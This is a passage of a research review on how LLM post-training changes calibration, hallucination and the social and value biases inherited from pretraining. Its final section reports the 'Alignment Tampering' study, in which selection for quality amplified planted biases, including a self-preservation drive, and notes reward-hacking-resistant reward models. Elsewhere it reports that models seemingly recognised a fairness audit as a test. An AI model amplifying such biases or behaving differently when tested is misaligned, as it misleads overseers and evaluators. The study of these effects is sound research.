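The MMLU study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offers the cleanest comparison because it separates the effect of post-training from that of the prompt format. Across six pairs of models given the same plain prompt, the average expected calibration error (ECE) from letter probabilities was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the post-trained ones. Chat format raised the post-trained average to 0.22, so most of the increase came from post-training. Accuracy also rose by just under five percentage points in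 all. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. Between the base model and the post-trained model in chat format, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

They also found that models report more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model for its confidence as a percentage. Confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher for answers in the assistant's turn, whereas sycophancy would raise it for answers in the user's turn. When the four options appeared as the models' own answers, confidence in them added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on how the models were asked, even though only one option could be right.

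However, the researchers wrote each option into the assistant's turn, so the models had not chosen these answers. Since three in four options were wrong, anything that lowered confidence was likely to improve ECE. The question also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer". The effect does seem to extend beyond multiple choice, since the gap was 10 points on GSM8K, which has no answer options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed a gap of 11 points on MMLU.

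For the effect of each training stage, the best evidence comes from OLMo 2. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested its 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They found the base model better calibrated than any of its successors when they took the average probability of an answer's tokens as its confidence. For the later checkpoints they also report ECE by other measures:

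| Source of confidence | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated probability | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

Calibration got worse at each stage when measured by token probability, but it improved by the other two measures. Tan and colleagues attribute the improvement in stated probability to the model getting better at following instructions. Whether DPO and RLVR harmed this model's calibration therefore depends on the measure.

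The SFT column is hard to reconcile with the theory, because SFT uses the same log-loss as pretraining and should also reward calibration. But the loss rewards matching the example responses, which usually give the right answer confidently whether or not the model learned the fact in pretraining. The model therefore learns to answer confidently even when it hasn't learned the fact. DPO's squeezing effect could then add to this overconfidence, as could reward models that favour confident answers, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite as a cause.

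### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and self-assessment

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that the models they call "base" had an ECE above 0.3 on competition mathematics before any RLVR. The starting models they name, such as Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had already been post-trained, so this result is not clear evidence against the claim that base models are well calibrated. It shows that RLVR often starts from poor calibration, but not how much of that came from pretraining.

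Base models can fairly be called well calibrated when they answer multiple-choice or short questions of a familiar kind. They lose their calibration when they reason at length, and the confidence percentages they state are poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17 to 0.52 in the MMLU study. Even their token probabilities can be poorly calibrated. When Tan and colleagues had base models score answers written by their post-trained versions, the ECE was between 0.21 and 0.32 on two harder sets of factual questions.

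Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because a model that is almost always certain becomes better calibrated when it is right more often. AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75, so confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

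They also report that overconfidence grew, as measured by a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By their formula, this can't be larger than ECE, because it adds up only some of the gaps that ECE does. Yet they give 0.362 after training, against an ECE of 0.248, so they must have calculated it differently. By the same measure, overconfidence in the model's stated percentages fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

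A sharper test of the theory comes from Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, to answer questions and then say "Yes" or "No" when asked whether its answer was correct. One copy learned by SFT and another by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct self-assessment. To maximise that reward, a model should say "Yes" with certainty whenever its chance of being right is above 50% and "No" otherwise. The table shows what happened on TriviaQA, with answers sorted into tenths by confidence:

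| Tenth of answers | SFT: right | SFT: confidence | GRPO: right | GRPO: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 8% | 17% | 14% | 0% |
| 4th | 23% | 31% | 30% | 0% |
| 5th | 44% | 46% | 44% | 1% |
| 6th | 64% | 64% | 67% | 96% |
| 8th | 91% | 86% | 89% | 100% |

The GRPO model's confidence jumps from near zero to near certainty as accuracy passes 50%, which is the pattern the reward encourages. Its confidence is too high when accuracy is above that threshold and too low when accuracy is below it. Before GRPO, the jump came at an accuracy of about 25 to 35%. GRPO moved the threshold to a sensible place but did not make the jump more gradual, and average expected calibration error (ECE) over seven tasks improved slightly, from 0.163 to 0.135.

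### How pretraining produces false statements

Calibration also plays a part in the inequality with which Kalai and colleagues link the errors a model generates to those it makes as a classifier of valid statements. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. The training text has distribution $p$, which gives errors no probability, and the base model has distribution $\hat p$. As a classifier, the model accepts a statement if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Call the set of accepted statements $\mathcal{A}$. If half of the test statements come from the training distribution and half are random errors, then

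$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|,$$

where err is the model's rate of generating errors and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate.

The proof starts from the fact that twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of training text it rejects plus the share of errors it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ under the model, so the share of errors the classifier accepts is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of training text the classifier rejects is at most the probability that the model generates a rejected statement, plus δ. The valid statements among those rejected have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ under the model, and the rest are errors. Adding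 these bounds gives the inequality.

Suppose a corpus states the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the model has learned half of them and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates for the rest. The classifier rejects every date for the people whose birthdays the model hasn't learned, so the classifier's error rate is 25%. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one and δ is zero, so the bound is 49.7%. The model's actual error rate is 49.9%.

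The inequality holds for any base model, but it is informative only when δ is small. Minimizing log-loss pushes δ down. If the model multiplied the probability of all accepted statements by a factor $s$ and rescaled, the slope of its loss at $s=1$ would be $\hat p(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})$, so a large δ would mean that this simple adjustment could lower the loss. A small δ is a much weaker condition than a low ECE, and even a model that gives every string the same probability meets it.

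A model that outputs "I don't know" for the 500 unfamiliar people makes no errors. Its δ is 0.5 because it often produces statements that the corpus doesn't contain, and this puts the bound below zero. Pretraining therefore makes falsehoods unavoidable only for a model that reproduces a corpus in which people state facts more often than they admit ignorance. Post-training doesn't have to keep the model matched to the corpus, so Kalai and colleagues need a separate explanation for the errors that remain afterward.

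### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how most benchmarks are scored, with one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so a model scores best by never abstaining. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the leading benchmarks to penalize wrong answers in this way, because a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

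The premise that benchmarks don't reward "I don't know" is largely sound. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that two standard exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, have no "I don't know" option. WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, is a partial exception, but its rubric tends to score "I don't know" below a fair answer with minor fabrications.

It is less clear that benchmark scores shape what models learn. Developers use these scores to choose between recipes and checkpoints, but they don't usually train on them. The argument applies more directly to RLVR, whose reward often has the same form as the scores. At a β of 10, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of guessing rather than abstaining by 2.7 if the guess has a 10% chance of being right, and by 148 if it has a 50% chance.

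The argument also explains guessing better than overconfidence, since a model could guess and admit that it was guessing. The rubric that Tan and colleagues gave their automatic judge accepts a hedged answer as correct if it contains the right information and nothing false, so that kind of grading doesn't penalize hedging. A penalty for abstaining also wouldn't explain why token probabilities seem to have become less calibrated during SFT in OLMo 2. Grading is a good explanation for why models keep answering when they should abstain, but their confident tone probably comes more from the example responses and raters' preferences.

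### Repairs and their cost in accuracy

The easiest repairs keep the model's answers and replace only its confidence. Tan and colleagues run each answer through the base model and use the average probability it gives the answer's tokens as the confidence. On TriviaQA, this cut OLMo 2's ECE from 0.212 to 0.027. Across five datasets and three models, average ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.16, a large improvement that still leaves calibration poor. The method does not reduce accuracy, but it needs the base model's weights and a second computation for every answer.

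A version that uses less compute trains a single linear layer to convert the post-trained model's final internal state into the base model's. It reached an average ECE of 0.19, so most of the information behind the base model's confidence is still easy to recover after post-training.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model to choose a temperature, a single number that divides the post-trained model's scores. A temperature of 2 would turn the 84/16 belief back into 70/30. Dividing the scores doesn't change the ranking of answers, so accuracy stays the same. The paper reports that when the two models agree on an answer, their predictions are similar through most of the network and only the final confidence is inflated. When they disagree, their predictions split sharply at some intermediate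 layer, and copying the base model's confidence would make the post-trained model underconfident. In those cases, the method therefore gives more weight to how steadily each model's prediction develops across later layers. On multiple-choice questions, it reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.108 to 0.029 and that of Gemma 3 27B from 0.238 to 0.052.

An even simpler repair is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model about it. None of these repairs changes what the model writes, so a user who sees only a confident paragraph doesn't benefit unless the developer displays the corrected figure or acts on it.

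Further SFT, which changes the model itself, reduced average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised average accuracy from 78.2% to 82.0% in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. Accuracy on TriviaQA, however, fell from 54.2% to 52.5%. The training data came from the training sets of the same seven benchmarks, so both gains may be smaller on other benchmarks. On GSM8K, training on the benchmark's own worked solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on correct solutions the model had written itself raised it to 94.6%.

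The improved confidence estimates were useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues had the model do so only when its confidence fell below a threshold. As they moved the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the original model always looked up documents for between 25% and 31% of questions. After SFT the range was 2% to 84%, and looking up documents for 58% of questions gave 95% of the accuracy gain from doing so for all of them.

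Developers can also include confidence in the reward. In a method called RLCR, the model states its confidence as a percentage, and a Brier penalty is subtracted from its reward. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is smallest when the model states exactly $p$. If a right answer earns one point, the expected total is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which still increases with accuracy, so the best policy is both accurate and calibrated.

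Training may still struggle to get there. Ma and colleagues prove that when a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right, a step that improves calibration by making those responses less likely also lowers accuracy. Their remedy, DCPO, applies the reward for correctness only to the tokens of the working and answer, and the reward for calibration only to the tokens that state the confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B with each method and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks:

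| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR was about one point less accurate than GRPO when both models had to state their confidence. GRPO reached 60.4% when it didn't have to state its confidence, about four points higher than RLCR. The loss was larger on some tests, such as a set of programming problems where accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%. DCPO avoided the loss on average in these experiments.

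However, DCPO's reward can itself make a model overconfident. It penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of the particular answer (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model is right 70% of the time and can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones, the target is 85% after a right answer and 35% after a wrong one. The model then minimises its average penalty by always saying 85%, which is almost the same overconfidence that squaring and renormalising its beliefs would produce.

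## Biases and spurious associations

A model can be well calibrated on average and still err in the same direction whenever a particular word, name or dialect appears. A common cause is a spurious association, in which a feature predicts the answer in the training data without being a reason for it. If every training photograph of a dog includes a person and no photograph of a cat does, an image classifier will learn to treat people as evidence of dogs.

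Social bias means describing or treating people differently because of the group they belong to. It often rests on a spurious association, as when a hate-speech classifier flags the harmless sentence "I am a Muslim". But even a real correlation can be an unfair basis for a decision. For example, most nurses are women, but that doesn't justify preferring a woman for a nursing job. A value leaning is a tendency to rank one good thing above another, such as freedom above love. Post-training can strengthen or weaken a value leaning, but there is no agreement on how strong it should be.

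Biases and spurious associations can pass from pretraining to a finished assistant by two routes. The policy starts post-training with the base model's weights, and the reward model that scores its outputs usually starts as a language model too.

### The dispute over bias transfer

Researchers argued about the first route before chat assistants became common. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain how a bias can survive fine-tuning with a classifier that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. For an example $x$ with label $y$, the gradient of the logistic loss is

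$$(\sigma(w^\top x) - y)\,x,$$

which is a multiple of the example itself. If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes. Suppose pretraining gave the presence of a person a weight of 2 in favour of "dog". After fine-tuning on a million photographs without people, a person in the picture would still multiply the odds of "dog" by $e^2$, or about 7.

Deep networks don't keep a separate weight for each such feature, so the team tested whether they behave similarly. They trained a classifier on photographs in which dogs, but not cats, always appeared with people, then fine-tuned it on photographs without people. The fine-tuned classifier was still highly sensitive to people, even when fine-tuning could change every layer. An ordinary classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, had learned to link yellow circles with tennis balls. After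 it was fine-tuned on a dataset without tennis balls, yellow circles pasted into images still affected its answers. They had no such effect on a classifier trained only on the fine-tuning dataset.

Fine-tuning could remove a bias if the fine-tuning data contradicted it. Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs used for pretraining, then added the same square at random to images of all classes in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning every layer removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it.

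Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, in line with earlier work by Steed and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to guess people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Adding random noise to BERT's word representations before fine-tuning hardly changed the bias of the resulting classifiers. The share of women in each occupation in the fine-tuning data explained more of the bias than BERT's associations between pronouns and occupations did.

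However, one of their results supports the view that bias carries over from pretraining. Deleting every mention of groups such as gay people from the toxic-comment data reduced bias only in networks that had never been pretrained. The pretrained version still labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, presumably because of how people use it on the web. Like the photographs without people, the cleaned data contained no examples that contradicted the association.

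Random noise is also a crude way to test whether reducing bias in the pretrained model helps. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) first trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to detect hate speech while relying less on the names of groups. They then fine-tuned it on new examples without this correction. It wrongly flagged 19% of harmless newspaper sentences that mentioned a group, compared with 25% for a model trained without the correction in both rounds. Applying the correction during the final round lowered the figure to 16%.

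So the two sides mostly studied different conditions. Fine-tuning data has the larger effect when it contains many examples of the feature, in a pattern that differs from pretraining, and fine-tuning can update the whole network. If the feature is missing from the data, the pretrained association is likely to survive. Alignment data covers a tiny part of what users might write, so it probably omits the features behind many associations.

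### Swapping the instruction data

Those experiments used classifiers that each did one narrow task. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases (systematic departures from rational judgement) in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The normalised difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias.

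To test whether biases come from pretraining or from instruction data, researchers took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction datasets that developers had used for them, Tulu-2 and Flan respectively. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds. Models that share a dataset should have similar bias scores if the instruction data causes the biases, while models that share a base model should have similar scores if pretraining causes them.

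The results clustered more by base model than by instruction data. The silhouette score is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.104 when the researchers grouped models by base, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Models with the same base were on average 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base. For models with the same instruction data, the difference was 4%. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

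The effect is real, but the grouping is loose, and the seed also mattered. Some biases were near zero with one seed and large with another, so one fine-tuned model is poor evidence about any single bias. The two base models also differ in architecture and size, so the comparison doesn't show that the pretraining text alone caused the effect.

Fine-tuning can change the base model's biases, as the scores before and after the original fine-tuning show. The table covers the certainty effect (an excessive preference for sure outcomes) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable).

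| Bias | OLMo: base | OLMo: fine-tuned | T5: base | T5: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The base models had almost no measurable bias. Fine-tuning produced most of the bias, but the base model influenced its direction. In the first two rows, most OLMo versions stayed negative and most T5 versions stayed positive even after the swap. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. But the base models may have scored near zero because they answered such questions almost at random, not because they were neutral.

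### Reward models that start with a leaning

A reward model's scores can depend on the language model it was built from. One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When each scored every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

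In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was a general pattern. They put 54 versions of the question to ten leading reward models built on Gemma or Llama. Half of the versions asked for the worst thing instead of the best. They compared how the models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the models weren't merely favouring familiar words.

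The differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based models were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, but both groups had more words about communion than about agency among their ten highest-scoring words. Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, and Gemma-based models averaged 5 and 0.

The leaning was already there before anyone trained a reward model. The team found the same pattern in the log-probabilities of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and in those of their base models. They also calculated, from the same log-ratio as in DPO, which reward would turn one model into the other. But a junk word can have a huge ratio even if neither model would ever say it, so they weighted each word by its average probability:

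$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p),$$

where $p$ is the word's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. "Freedom" had the highest score in the vocabulary. "Love" had the second lowest, after a formatting mark. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap tended to widen as the models got larger.

Preference data reduced the leaning but did not reliably remove it. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two small instruction-tuned models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early, then stayed roughly constant for the last two-thirds of training. About 100,000 pairs largely closed it, but did not close the gap between models built on Qwen and those built on Gemma or Llama. Another group's reward models still showed a large gap after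 more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

A likely reason is that raters mostly compare answers to practical questions and rarely have to choose between freedom and love. The preference pairs therefore provide little evidence about that choice, just as photographs without people provide no evidence about whether people tend to appear with dogs.

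The biases of a policy and a reward model from the same family can reinforce each other, because the reweighting formula adds the reward model's bias to the policy's. If the policy produces "freedom" rather than "love" 60% of the time and the reward model scores "freedom" just 0.1 higher, a β of 10 raises the share of "freedom" to 80%. The experiments measured scores for very short answers, so they don't show how much such a bias changes the advice an assistant gives.

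Reward models also have social biases. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often scored texts in African American English below matching texts in mainstream English, and agreed with human preferences 4% less often on the African American English texts. A policy trained with such a reward model would learn to avoid the dialect, even when replying to people who use it. Raters as well as the base model may have contributed to this bias. When another model supplies the preference labels, its biases also enter the reward.

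### Overt and covert bias

Developers test chatbots for open racism and train them to avoid it, but few do the same for prejudice against dialects. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects. They gave language models tweets in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and measured the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as descriptions of the writer. They call an association covert when dialect alone triggers it, and overt when the prompt names African Americans.

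The paper compares GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. It rates the adjectives that each model most associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the rating rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The rating of the adjectives most associated with African American English went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could easily explain. In this report's terms, training corrected the overt bias but preserved the covert one. The gap between the two widened, as the paper says, because the overt associations improved. The comparison covers only one pair of models and nine prompts, so it could have missed a moderate change in the covert bias.

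The bias affected the models' decisions in artificial tests. In mock trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the conviction rate across several models was 68.7% when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Post-training corrects only the associations that its data covers, as we would expect from the experiments on bias transfer.

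In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report that post-training can even amplify a covert bias. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. In explicit prompts, they asked whether the model agreed that "black" is related to words such as "revolver", and in implicit prompts, they asked it to match "black" and "white" with such words. After post-training, agreement with the explicit statements fell from 49.6% to 8.1% (a shift of −2.4 in log-odds), but the share of implicit answers that matched "black" with something negative rose from 64.1% to 91.4% (+1.8). An unbiased model would have scored 50% on the implicit prompts.

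The second result is less clearly about race. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the figure was almost the same, at 93.6%. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colours, it dropped to 38.5%. Tests of the internal states of the smaller 8B version suggest that the post-trained model represents the two words mainly as colours, while the base model represents both meanings. Sun and colleagues argue that safety training therefore fails to take effect, and they reduced the bias by inserting internal activity associated with race. But people also link black with bad things in phrases unrelated to race, and a model that reads the word as a colour may be repeating that symbolism. The experiment shows that post-training changed how the model interprets an ambiguous word, but it is weaker evidence that the model became more prejudiced against Black people.

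Alignment fine-tuning doesn't always reduce overt bias either. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, then asked them whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements. The share of "yes" answers rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during SFT. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to agree with users. The test also counts a base model as unbiased when it rambles instead of answering, which would exaggerate the increase. Conversely, *Silenced Biases* (2025) warns that benchmarks can understate bias in models that refuse to answer, because they often count refusals as acceptable even though the model may have given a stereotyped answer if it hadn't refused.

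### Tests on newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of job applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically White name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced applicants with White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The paper attributes this reversal to post-training, which is plausible, but it didn't test the base models.

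Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models may have recognised the test. When shown the same application under four names, they gave all four the same rank, and when asked later what the request was for, they usually called it a test of fairness or bias. But when the researchers disguised the test by varying the applicants' qualifications, the models volunteered that explanation only about 2% of the time, and there was still no detectable difference by race. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one an earlier study had found in decisions about charitable aid.

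Such averages can hide biases in opposite directions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that non-White candidates had an advantage when a job advert used inclusive language and a disadvantage when it used coded language about cultural fit. A developer who tested only neutral adverts could miss both effects.

Reasoning before answering reduces some covert biases. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used a word-association test from *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). The model pairs each word in a list, such as "salary" or "children", with one of two names, and scores 1 if every pairing follows the stereotype and 0 if the pairings are balanced. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score over 15 stereotypes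 fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3, which reasons, scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't, but the two models may differ in other ways that affect the score. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. It also had no such effect on associations unrelated to social groups, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. Perhaps reasoning helps some models identify that the task involves a stereotype, which would reduce bias only if their training had taught them to avoid stereotypes.

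Dialect bias has been more persistent. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) measured how ten open-weight models described would-be tenants, neighbours and roommates. Negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after a sentence in African American English than after the same sentence in standard English. All ten models showed the bias when describing roommates. The size of the effect is doubtful, because replacing the dialect difference with a trivial one, such as liking red or blue, changed the scores almost as much. Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of "loud" and "quiet" by nearly the same amount, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype.

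Naming a dialect in the prompt can increase a model's bias against its speakers. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects' ratings grew when a model saw both versions of a tweet together, and grew further when the prompt said which dialect each was in. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found more bias when the prompt named a dialect than when it only used one. In that study, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini almost always linked dialect speakers with the word "uneducated".

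These results seem to contradict those of Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models responded more favorably when the prompt was explicit. But their explicit prompts named a race, and developers have worked hard on how models respond on the subject of race. They have focused much less on dialects, so a prompt that names one may strengthen the stereotype without triggering any safety training. If so, whether a bias survives depends more on whether post-training addressed it than on how openly the prompt raises the subject.

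Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the gap between the scores on several traits when the model rated the tweets separately, as in training, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared them side by side. A developer who plans to use a model to rank applicants should therefore include direct comparisons in both the training data and the tests.

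## When the model's own outputs or judgments train it

Much of the data used in post-training comes from the model being trained, so a flaw in the model can affect the data meant to correct that flaw. The model usually writes the responses that raters compare and sometimes judges them too. Developers also reuse its outputs as examples for later models.

Training a model on its own outputs doesn't by itself make a flaw more common on average. Suppose developers draw 100 responses from a model, refit the model to match them exactly, and repeat. If the model starts with a flaw in 10% of its responses, the expected share after each round is still 10%, but chance moves the actual share up or down until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays. The flaw therefore has a 90% chance of eventually disappearing and a 10% chance of spreading to every response. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM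 Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for gradient training. When a model trains on its own unselected samples, the expected probability of each response hardly changes in a small step, while the variety of responses falls on average under certain conditions. Usually, a flaw moves in a consistent direction only if something selects among the responses.

### How selecting for quality can select for bias

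Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that selecting its better answers also selected for a bias. They used the word "AI" as a harmless stand-in for the bias. When a prompt contained a certain common phrase, the model gave either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor one that didn't. Selection can reinforce the bias even if the model has no plan and no knowledge of its training, although the word "tampering" suggests intent.

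The model first wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the team paired the best with the worst. In 41% of pairs, only the preferred response mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, at 36% to 1%. Between responses with otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself.

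The team then trained a reward model on these pairs. The labels record which response won but not why. If every good answer in the data mentions AI and no poor answer does, a reward model that gives two points for quality and none for the word fits the labels exactly as well as one that gives a point for each. The trained model did learn to credit the word, and in new pairs with otherwise similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher 77% of the time.

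Optimising this reward with PPO raised the share of responses that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. DPO, trained directly on the pairs, had the same effect, and best-of-16 raised the share from 20% to 60%. The PPO result is unsurprising given a penalty coefficient of 0.001, which makes β 1,000. At the optimum, a reward gap of 0.01 then multiplies the odds of the favoured response by about 22,000. The test prompts were an ordinary sample, and most presumably lacked the special phrase, so the habit had also spread beyond the prompts where the team had planted it. Any new round of comparisons would start from a model that nearly always mentioned AI.

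Best-of-N also amplified nine more worrying biases, including sexism, brand promotion and a drive for self-preservation. The amplification depended on the biased responses being better. When they were only slightly better, best-of-16 raised the keyword's rate from 11% to 33%, and when they were no better, it didn't raise the rate.

Hahm and colleagues found that best-of-N amplified the word "AI" even with independent reward models. The four public ones they tried scored responses without the word higher when the content was similar, but the language model's good answers were the ones that contained it. The covariance theorem predicts this result because it concerns the responses a model actually gives. Developers who test a reward model only on pairs of responses with similar content could therefore conclude that it counteracts a bias it will amplify.

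The biased preference data could also affect other models. PPO with reward models trained on this data raised the keyword's rate from 10% to 21% in a version of Qwen3-4B without the planted link between the keyword and quality, and from 11% to 15% in a version of Llama 3.2 3B. These increases are much smaller than in the original model, where the reward model's bias and the planted link both contributed.

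The main experiment exaggerates the quality gap, because the team wrote the poor answers to be unhelpful and even dangerous. It is still unknown whether ordinary training creates such links strongly enough to matter. The possibility is worth taking seriously partly because, in earlier work the paper cites, reward models trained to favour true statements also acquired a political leaning.

### Mitigations that also reduced quality

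One possible remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons from the optimised policy. Hahm and colleagues did this for five rounds, restarting the policy from the initial model each time. The bias grew rapidly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By then, both responses in many new pairs contained the word, so the data favoured it less. But the responses also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

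Three reward models designed to resist reward hacking did no better. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the bias reached 100%, while responses beat the initial model's over 90% of the time. InfoRM, which is designed to discard irrelevant information, and RRM, which augments the data to separate quality from artefacts, limited the bias to 59% and 67% respectively, but their win rates reached only 64% and 70%. Under best-of-N, all three amplified the bias by nearly the same amount.

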